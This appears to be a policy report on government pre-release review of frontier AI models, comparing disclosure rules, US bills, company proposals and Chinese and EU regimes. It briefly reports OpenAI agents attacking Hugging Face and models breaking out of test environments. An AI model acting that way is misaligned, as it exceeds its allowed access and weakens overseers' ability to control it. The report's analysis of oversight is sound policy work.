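A government can have several agencies review a model and still hold one person responsible for the decision. Each agency would sign and date its recommendation before political appointees met to discuss the case. One named official would then sign the decision and explain where it departs from the specialists' advice. This might add a day or two to the review, and staff who expect investigators to read their memos may write more cautiously.

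Inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, could check these records, but they offer limited protection from a president, who can dismiss them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. The congressional intelligence and commerce committees should therefore have access to the same files, including the classified parts.

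## What is kept secret and what is disclosed

Congressional committees and inspectors general can read secret files, but a small developer, a foreign ally or a hospital that wants early access to a model has to rely on what the government publishes. In 2026 the United States published very little about its reviews. In June, officials told their civilian testing office to stop issuing reports on models. In August, they finished the rules for the voluntary framework but showed them only to invited companies.

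Some secrecy is necessary, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains information about how to build one. But the case for secrecy is much stronger for some of the information a review produces than for the rest.

| What a review could publish | Strongest reason for secrecy | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: who submits a model, who reviews it, deadlines, how to object | They may describe how the government guards unreleased models, which would help a thief | Developers can't prepare, or show that an official broke the rules |
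| Threshold | A developer could train a model to score just below it | Officials can widen or narrow the review without anyone noticing |
| Test methods | Developers could train on the questions; weapons questions are dangerous in themselves | Outside scientists can't find mistakes in the tests |
| Results for one model | Attackers learn which model to use, and for what | Likely victims can't prepare; nobody can check the company's own account |
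| Decision and reasons | Reasons may reveal intelligence, or a flaw the company has not fixed | Nobody can compare how officials treated two companies |
| Who took part | Reviewers may face threats or lobbying; hackers may target trusted partners | Conflicts of interest and missing expertise stay hidden |
| Yearly totals | With so few models, a total may identify a company | Congress can't tell whether the review is slow, strict or short of staff |

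The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and weakest for yearly totals, because frontier model releases are international news and most delays become known anyway.

Whether to keep the threshold secret is a harder question. The June order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that submits several models could work out roughly where the threshold lies. Secrecy would then do little to stop the companies most able to game the threshold, and it would keep everyone else from seeing when it changes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could expand or narrow the review's scope without public notice. Officials could address this by announcing whenever they raise or lower the threshold, without disclosing the score.

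### The framework of August 2026

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. Officials presented the final version at a meeting on 4 August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Even the companies involved were essentially relying on memory, according to *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those at the meeting.

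The public knows about the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". One source said the government's definition amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model. A month after the meeting, sources still could not tell Axios how a developer should approach the government or who would review its model. They also said the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before officials finished it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

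The order classifies only the benchmarking process, as the watchdog group Protect Democracy points out in a court filing, so the White House is free to publish the rest. But the order does not require it to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Officials have given few reasons for keeping the framework secret. One told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two other reasons, national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons.

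National security is a good reason to withhold parts of the framework, such as how the government stores unreleased models, but a poor reason to withhold the whole document, since officials had already shown it to a room full of company staff. The fact that the document is still changing is an even weaker reason. NIST published two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework for comment before finishing it in 2023, and the comments helped improve it.

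Developers also want confidentiality. The law firm Jenner & Block writes in *New AI Executive Order* that companies submitting models will consider it critical that their information is protected from further disclosure, including through public records requests. But the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The government could publish its own procedures without exposing any company's model.

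Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of a voluntary system. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies the White House did not brief may decline a review because they know too little about it. Officials had told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

### The campaign to publish it

On 3 August, the day before the meeting, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials a letter with nine questions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Full answers would reveal most of what matters in the framework, even though the senators did not ask for its text. The answers would cover the standards for restricting a model, the legal basis, the agencies and officials who decide, and how a company can rebut a finding. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified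 annex if necessary.

The senators' argument is mainly economic. They fear that customers who can't predict when the US government will restrict an American model will choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they mention that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the suspension caused the rise.

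Officials may informally request changes to a model, perhaps while mentioning export controls. In one of their nine questions, the senators asked how the administration records such requests under the Federal Records Act and other laws. This question may be the most important, because publishing the framework would not reveal a condition that an official set by telephone.

The coalition letter of 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has 28 signatories, including the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but ask it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They add that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own AI laws.

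Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, makes a similar distinction. Chilson told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Others have tried to obtain the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a request and called final decisions like this one "textbook public records". Protect Democracy filed its own requests on 7 August, asking four government bodies for the text, the participating companies and the legal authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and none of the four had produced a record by 1 September, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). That day, Protect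 Democracy asked a federal court in Washington to order release by the end of the month.

The framework was not published by that date. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking about industry's influence on the document. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

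### CAISI's model reports

The government has published results for individual models before. In November and December 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The instruction came from the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reports that CAISI would continue testing but send the results through internal government channels. Both accounts give national security as the reason.

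CAISI, the federal AI-testing unit, had published only a few of its evaluations before the White House ordered it to stop. It had also chosen which ones to publish, so the public reports were never a fair sample. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) overstates the loss when it objects that the office had built a public record of more than 40 evaluations.

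There is no public sign that the White House has withdrawn the instruction. Some work involving CAISI was made public in October, when Scale AI published results from DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with the office, but the tests and the report were the company's. The public has had to rely on journalists and the developers for information about CAISI's own work on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

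The stop therefore gives developers more control over how the public hears about government tests. Anthropic's account of CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards may be accurate, but if CAISI had also expressed doubts, it could not have published them. A developer that wants to sell a model should not be the only public source for a government evaluator's opinion of it.

DualChem also suggests a way to publish results without publishing tests, since Scale released the scores but kept the questions private. A government could do the same when it reports on a hacking test, and could delay the report until the developer had fixed any specific flaw. Attackers would still learn which model performed best, but they can often learn that from the developer, as when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cyber capability.

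### P3CO and risky pathogen research

The US health department's review of dangerous virus research combined public rules with secret decisions. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The department ended the pause in December 2017 with the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework.

Under P3CO, the funding agency, normally part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), referred a grant proposal to a panel of federal officials if it judged that the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness, and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. The panel weighed the risks and benefits against published criteria, and the agency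 then decided whether to fund the work.

By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. It had approved two bird-flu projects in 2018, but the public learned of the approvals from *Science* magazine in February 2019. The department did not name the panel's members or publish their reviews, which it said contained proprietary information and details of grant competitions.

Three reviews in five years could mean that very little research met the definition, or that funding agencies were reluctant to refer projects they wanted to support. Outsiders could not tell which, because they did not know how many borderline proposals the agencies had considered but not referred. One such decision became public only after the pandemic began. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that it had found a grant for bat-coronavirus research in Wuhan to be outside the framework, because nobody had shown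 that those viruses infected people. NIH also said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. NIH may have been right to place the grant outside the framework, but no outside scientist could have questioned that decision when it was made.

In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the P3CO framework did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so funding agencies might refer too few projects. It recommended that the department develop a standard and share non-sensitive information about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. The department could describe reviewers' expertise without naming them, for example by saying that a panel included two virologists, a biosafety engineer and an ethicist. This would protect reviewers from harassment while letting outsiders notice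 if a specialist was missing.

A broader policy was due to replace P3CO on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the broader policy. The order also called for publishing information about the affected projects, including those that officials had stopped, as long as this did not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. That would have made oversight much more open than it was under P3CO, but the science office missed its September deadline. NIH had meanwhile asked researchers to identify their own projects that might fall under the pause, so scientists had to apply a broad definition before they had detailed rules, much as AI developers now have to guess whether they have built a covered frontier model.

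The P3CO case is a reason to publish how many frontier models officials screened and decided not to review. A report listing only completed reviews would look the same whether the government had caught every dangerous model or missed most of them.

### OIRA and the unofficial queue

The White House has reviewed agencies' regulations for decades through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of its budget office. If the Labor Department wants to limit a dangerous dust in workplaces, it sends OIRA a draft rule. OIRA consults other agencies, may ask for changes, and then either lets the department publish the rule or returns it.

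President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule. The budget director can extend that once by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency that wrote the rule can request an extension with no stated maximum. The order requires OIRA to keep a public log of the rules under review and of its contacts with outsiders, and to explain in writing why it returns a rule. After the agency publishes the rule, OIRA must release the documents the two exchanged during the review. The agency must identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion.

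Curtis Copeland measured the delays in *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on how agencies work. Reviews took an average of 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Senior agency staff told Copeland that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election.

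The slowest reviews far exceeded the limit. OIRA received a proposed rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease, in February 2011 and finished reviewing it in August 2013. The open-ended extension made this possible. Lisa Heinzerling, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency's policy office, later wrote that OIRA would call an agency and ask it to request more time. The agency had then formally chosen the delay, just as companies formally choose to withdraw and refile their notice of a foreign takeover.

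The official averages also left out time spent in informal review. Agencies often showed OIRA a draft before submitting it formally, and staff told Copeland that they increasingly needed OIRA's permission to submit. The 90-day review period did not start until formal submission, and OIRA did not apply its disclosure duties before then. If a rule spent 100 days in informal review and 60 in formal review, the public record showed only the 60. GAO had reported in 2003 that OIRA said it could have its greatest influence during informal review, which was also the stage least visible to outsiders.

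Informal contact should be allowed because early advice helps both agencies and AI developers, but the record should include that contact. In December 2013, the Administrative Conference urged OIRA to follow the order's time limits where possible and, when a review was likely to exceed 180 days, to explain the delay to the public or return the rule.

OIRA's log was still useful because anyone could look up how long the silica rule had been waiting, which let unions and safety groups complain about a specific delay. Frontier models have no equivalent log. When GPT-5.6 was under discussion in June, the public could not see when the government first got access, which agencies were testing the model, or what they still had to finish.

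### What the government could publish

A published framework with a classified annex would meet most of the coalition's demands. The public part would define a covered model in words, name the agencies that review it, and set out the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and how to contest a finding. The annex would hold the test questions, the threshold score and any intelligence about attackers. The charter for deciding whether to disclose software flaws already sets public rules for secret cases. Officials could update the public part as often as they liked, provided they dated each version and kept the old ones available.

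For each model, the lead agency could publish a one-page notice on the day of release. It would list the date the government first had access, even informally, along with the agencies that took part, the outcome and any conditions. A notice for GPT-5.6 could have made clear whether officials approved its first customers one by one or only received a list. If explaining the outcome would reveal an unfixed flaw, officials could state in the notice that they were withholding their reasons and set a date to reconsider.

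Disclosure is more difficult when the government holds back a model that has not been announced, because an immediate notice could reveal the company's plans to competitors. The agency could delay the notice until the model is released, or for six months if the company abandons it. If the government restricts a model already in use, the agency should publish a notice the same day, because customers will see the restrictions anyway.

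Yearly statistics would reveal little sensitive information. CFIUS publishes annual figures on far more sensitive business deals, and the Patent Office publishes the number of secrecy orders without revealing the inventions. An AI report could give the number of models screened, reviewed, delayed and released with conditions, along with disagreements between agencies and changes to the threshold. It should count waiting time in calendar days from first access. With perhaps 30 models a year, averages would be unreliable, so the report should list each model's time separately.

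Congress can't judge the quality of a classified test from totals alone. It needs staff with security clearances who can read the annex and the test reports, preferably including someone who has built or tested models. Secrecy rules would stop these staff from telling the public what they found, so their influence would depend on whether members of Congress were willing to act on a warning they couldn't explain publicly. The staff could still notice if a threshold had not changed for a year, or if no biologist had checked a biological test.

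An inspector general could examine a sample of decisions each year and publish an unclassified summary. But the review is spread over several departments, each with its own inspector general, and none of them can easily see the whole file. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a precedent. It requires the inspectors general of several departments to report jointly every two years on how agencies share information about cyber threats. A joint audit of AI reviews could follow one model through every agency that handled it.

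Since the president can dismiss inspectors general, GAO should have the same access they do. GAO works for Congress, and the president can't remove its head. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI review with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. An auditor of AI reviews would likewise need the full framework, even if the White House never published it.

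## Complete designs compared

A government must combine its choices of triggers, testers, deadlines and remedies into one design. Most designs that governments have built or proposed resemble one of four, which differ mainly in who can stop a release and whom that person must consult first.

### Four ways to organise a review

The simplest design has a single regulator that consults other agencies. The regulator receives the model, tests it or licenses someone else to do so, and decides on its release. NSA or the health department can send advice, but the regulator can ignore it. A developer deals with one office, and the public knows whom to blame. However, the regulator may know little about the field in which a model is dangerous, as when FDA's drug reviewers had to judge what genetically engineered salmon would do if they escaped. A developer who loses can normally go to court under the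 Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, unless Congress has barred such suits, as it did for export controls.

A lead agency has less freedom when its advisers are fixed. As in export licensing, the same departments see every file in their fields, answer in writing by a deadline, and can take a disagreement to more senior officials and finally to the president.

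In a committee of equals, no agency can decide alone. If the committee needs consensus, as CFIUS does, any member can hold up a decision. If it votes, the majority may outvote the only member that understands the danger.

The remaining design separates testing from the power to restrict a model. A testing body examines the model and reports, and the company may then release it whatever the result. A separate official can use an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an acute danger. The United States had an improvised version of this in June 2026, with CAISI as the tester and Commerce holding the emergency power. Companies have less to fear from testers who can't block a release. But the official with the emergency power may act without the testers' findings, as Commerce may have done with Fable 5.

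### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

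Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of a single regulator. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the default would be refusal. Private verification organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formal licensing would still be more predictable than June's letters to Anthropic.

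In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It has no Republican sponsor. The main practical objection, which applies to any system that refuses by default, is that a shortage of staff would hold up safe models too.

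The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Reviews that start only at release miss that internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

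The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to build them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To limit capability growth, CAISI would first need a way to measure it. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could help. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors.

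In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, the bill's one Republican backer, likes that it adds outside checks and lets Utah set its own safeguards. The outline proposes due process for developers, civil penalties for violations and more public reporting.

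Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. At OpenAI's pace last summer, a company could release about ten major models before the standards applied. Until then, the SAFE Act would work like the fourth design, with an emergency power and whatever testing the companies accepted. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff every day could also adopt the company's point of view, a problem the FAA had with Boeing.

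Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft of its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. The legal institute LawAI advised Congress not to pass that draft as written, but thought a version with narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill limited only new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and Trahan's latest revision does not restrict stronger state laws.

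Under the July bill, licensed private organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. Developers would report on each new model and on incidents. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only internally. This is the fourth design because the private checkers would examine the company's procedures and Commerce would intervene only in an emergency. The revised bill still relies on private verification and has no binding federal safety standards.

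The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July bill, likes that the bill keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and reserves government intervention for imminent catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill limited state law and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a more basic complaint. A weak office would be a serious problem in this design, because the same department must license the verifiers and be ready to issue an emergency order.

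The July bill had Republican and Democratic sponsors and was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revision.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute set out three minimum demands: binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE Act would meet all three, while the revised FRONTIER Act fails the one on standards. However, keeping state laws would complicate the division of work if a state such as California added its own pre-release review, because developers would then face another reviewer that no federal timetable controls.

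Other lawmakers have proposed placing a single regulator elsewhere. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is partly meant to give Congress test data for writing later rules. Senator Bernie Sanders would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

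In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Lawmakers seem to disagree more about which department should run the review than about whether a single department should run it. Putting one department in charge makes a bill easier to write and the regulator easier to hold responsible, but it leaves open what happens when the NSA or a weapons laboratory thinks the regulator is making a mistake.

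### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

In early June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Developers would publish safety frameworks and reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets, and hire an independent auditor every year. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. The blueprint therefore covers the testing half of the fourth design, and the emergency half would depend on powers officials already have.

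OpenAI's stated reason is that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic institutions need reliable information to decide it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, replies that the compulsory test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harms to give companies a reason to act on bad results, but it includes liability only as a principle and doesn't specify what a court would have to find to hold a company liable.

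Khan also shows that OpenAI's plan does not define "severe risk", the term that determines what companies must evaluate and when they may be liable. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Similarly, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress cancelled state laws before CAISI's methods were ready, the country would temporarily have neither. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy of each report with a regulator, so that someone can check what they redacted.

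Anthropic answered eight days later with a plan modelled on aviation safety that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The bill it circulated to lawmakers in the autumn tightly limits when the government could use that power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

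Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would examine the companies and their models periodically, and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The Next Web reported in October that the government would have to prove its case to a court before blocking a model. That requirement would give a developer much better protection than Anthropic had in June.

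An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a set of "sensible policies" that follow the June plan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That depends partly on whether export controls remain available. Commerce can currently use them to restrict a model without showing that anyone will die, although no court has ruled on whether this is lawful. If the bill's test became the only ground for a restriction, officials would lose that option.

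The $1 billion and 50-person figures resemble those in California's SB 53, but California uses them to define the disasters that companies must plan for. Proving in court that such a disaster is imminent is much harder than planning for one, especially before release, when no attacker has the model yet. The bill would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work. It might also have kept a more dangerous model on sale until someone used it to cause harm. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic told The Next Web it would rewrite that part.

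### Private certifiers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts and Anthropic's bill rely heavily on private testers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would rely on private bodies even more. The government would authorise several of them, and a developer could choose to join one. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. A developer that didn't join could still release its models but would face the ordinary risk of being sued.

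Under Ball's system, therefore, no public body decides on individual releases, and there is no review period or default rule that can stop a model. A certifier could make government testing a condition of membership, since Ball lists national-security tests among the safeguards a governance system should encourage. But if the tests went badly, the certifier could at most withhold or withdraw its approval. An emergency power would have to come from another law.

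Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and wants several private bodies to try different methods. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) similarly argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal agency. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* in the Washington Examiner, giving CAISI more money might not be enough, because nobody yet knows how much testing it takes to call a powerful model safe, and the few independent groups that do the best work depend on whatever access companies grant them. Licensing could bring these groups investment and reliable access.

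Competition between certifiers could also reward the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business elsewhere. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. It would be simpler for the government to assign each developer a certifier and collect the fee itself, but that would remove much of the competition Ball wants. Khan points out that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers might be faster as well as more independent.

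The White House is acting before Congress settles this. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If nobody acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private organisations | Commerce | Release | Trahan's revision has no formal Republican sponsor |
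| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | The new regulator in Commerce | No release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Release, if the model has been tested and meets federal standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Commerce, if it persuades a court | Release | Draft circulated to lawmakers |
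| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus yearly private audits | Nobody, under the blueprint | Release | Company proposal |
| Ball's certifiers | Competing private bodies | Nobody; a certifier can withhold approval | Release, without the legal protection | Academic proposal |

### China and the European Union

China and the European Union already have compulsory systems. In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies, including the ministries for education, science, industry and public security, issued interim rules on generative AI services, which took effect that August. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the group and handles registration, so the system loosely resembles a lead agency with other ministries involved. The ministries wrote the rules together but do not vote on each product.

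A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service capable of shaping opinion must assess its safety and register it. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them about political or discriminatory content. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions. The regulator's local office examines the file before the national office does, and either can ask for changes.

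The 2023 rules set no deadline for this decision, and a company can't lawfully launch until it has registered, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal. A company could try to challenge a refusal in China's administrative courts, but it would be suing the office that must approve its next product. The regulator publishes a list of registered services, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024, but not the assessments behind them. The list shows that a government can process many models before launch. It is weaker evidence that a government could review as many for dangerous capabilities, because a company can check whether a chatbot refuses political questions far more easily than a laboratory can find out whether it helps make a virus. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

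The European Union's AI Act requires no approval before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the law's compute threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign. Under the code, developers send the Commission's AI Office a risk report at about the time a model goes on sale.

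In the EU, the developer does the first testing. The AI Office can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a danger. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

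The EU thus has a single regulator that acts mostly after release. The AI Office doesn't delay safe models, and unlike CAISI it can compel a company to cooperate. But it may not see the full evidence of a danger until customers already have the model. The law also covers only models placed on the European market, so the office had no authority over Mythos while Anthropic was offering it to selected American partners.

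### One model under four reviews

Suppose a company submits a hosted model for review on day 0. The model is better at breaking into networks than any on the market, but its biological skills are in dispute. Specialists at an Energy Department laboratory think it explains a step where amateurs usually get stuck, while the health department's scientists think anyone could find the same explanation in published papers. A study with volunteers could settle the question, but testers can't start it before day 12 or finish it before day 35. The company wants to launch on day 21, the same day as a rival whose model has already passed review.

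The obvious remedy for the hacking result is to limit the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers. The biological question is whether to wait two more weeks for the study. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm the model would do in two weeks on the market if it is, and *C* the loss from a two-week delay. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*.

Waiting is justified if the harm, *H*, is more than about 3.3 times the cost of delay, *C*, when Energy puts *p* at 30%, or more than 50 times when the health department puts it at 2%. If a filter blocked 90% of the dangerous help, waiting would be better than a filtered release only if *H* were more than about 33 times *C* on Energy's estimate, or 500 times on the health department's. The agencies could therefore agree on a filtered release even if they still disagreed about the biological risk.

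The table shows a plausible course for each design. The committee needs consensus.

| Day | Single regulator in Commerce | Lead agency with advisers | Committee of equals | Testers and a separate emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regulator accepts the file | Lead agency sends the model to NSA, CISA, Energy and the health department | Every member receives the model | CAISI receives the model |
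| 8 | Regulator requires limits on hacking functions | NSA recommends the same limits | Members agree on the same limits | CAISI advises the limits and warns CISA |
| 12 | Energy and the health department send conflicting advice | Energy objects in writing; the lead agency sides with the health department | Members split | CAISI reports the disagreement to the company |
| 15 | Regulator chooses between the two opinions | Energy appeals | Energy insists on waiting for the study | Company chooses its own safeguards |
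| 19 | Regulator approves the release | Senior officials vote | Company withdraws and files again | No official has a decision to make |
| 21 | Company and rival launch | Both launch, with a biology filter if Energy wins | Only the rival launches | Company and rival launch |
| 35 | Regulator can change the conditions | Lead agency can reopen the case | Committee decides with the study in hand | Emergency official decides whether to act |

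The single regulator can settle the biological dispute in one meeting, but it may have no staff who can judge the two opinions. Commerce promotes American exports, and the company would certainly remind it of the rival's launch, so Commerce would probably accept the reassuring opinion. Its most likely mistake is to approve a model that poses a real biological danger. If Energy were the regulator, it might well wait too long to approve the model.

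This design is most likely to stall before day 0, if the regulator keeps finding the file incomplete, or when several companies apply at once. Either problem would stop the launch under the MONITOR Act. Under the SAFE Act, government evaluators would already be working at the company, so they could start the volunteer study during training and finish it before the launch.

With a lead agency and fixed advisers, the senior officials at least know that the warning comes from the Energy Department, which has the weapons laboratories. A filtered release is the obvious compromise, and someone has the authority to impose it. The review stalls if those officials can't meet by day 19, or if the lead agency keeps the file after Energy objects.

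This design can also fail without anyone noticing. If Energy's one available specialist is ill in the second week, the department misses its deadline and is counted as consenting. The most likely error is again to release a dangerous model, either because busy specialists didn't respond or because officials outvoted them. If officials outvoted them, Energy's written objection would make the mistake easier to trace.

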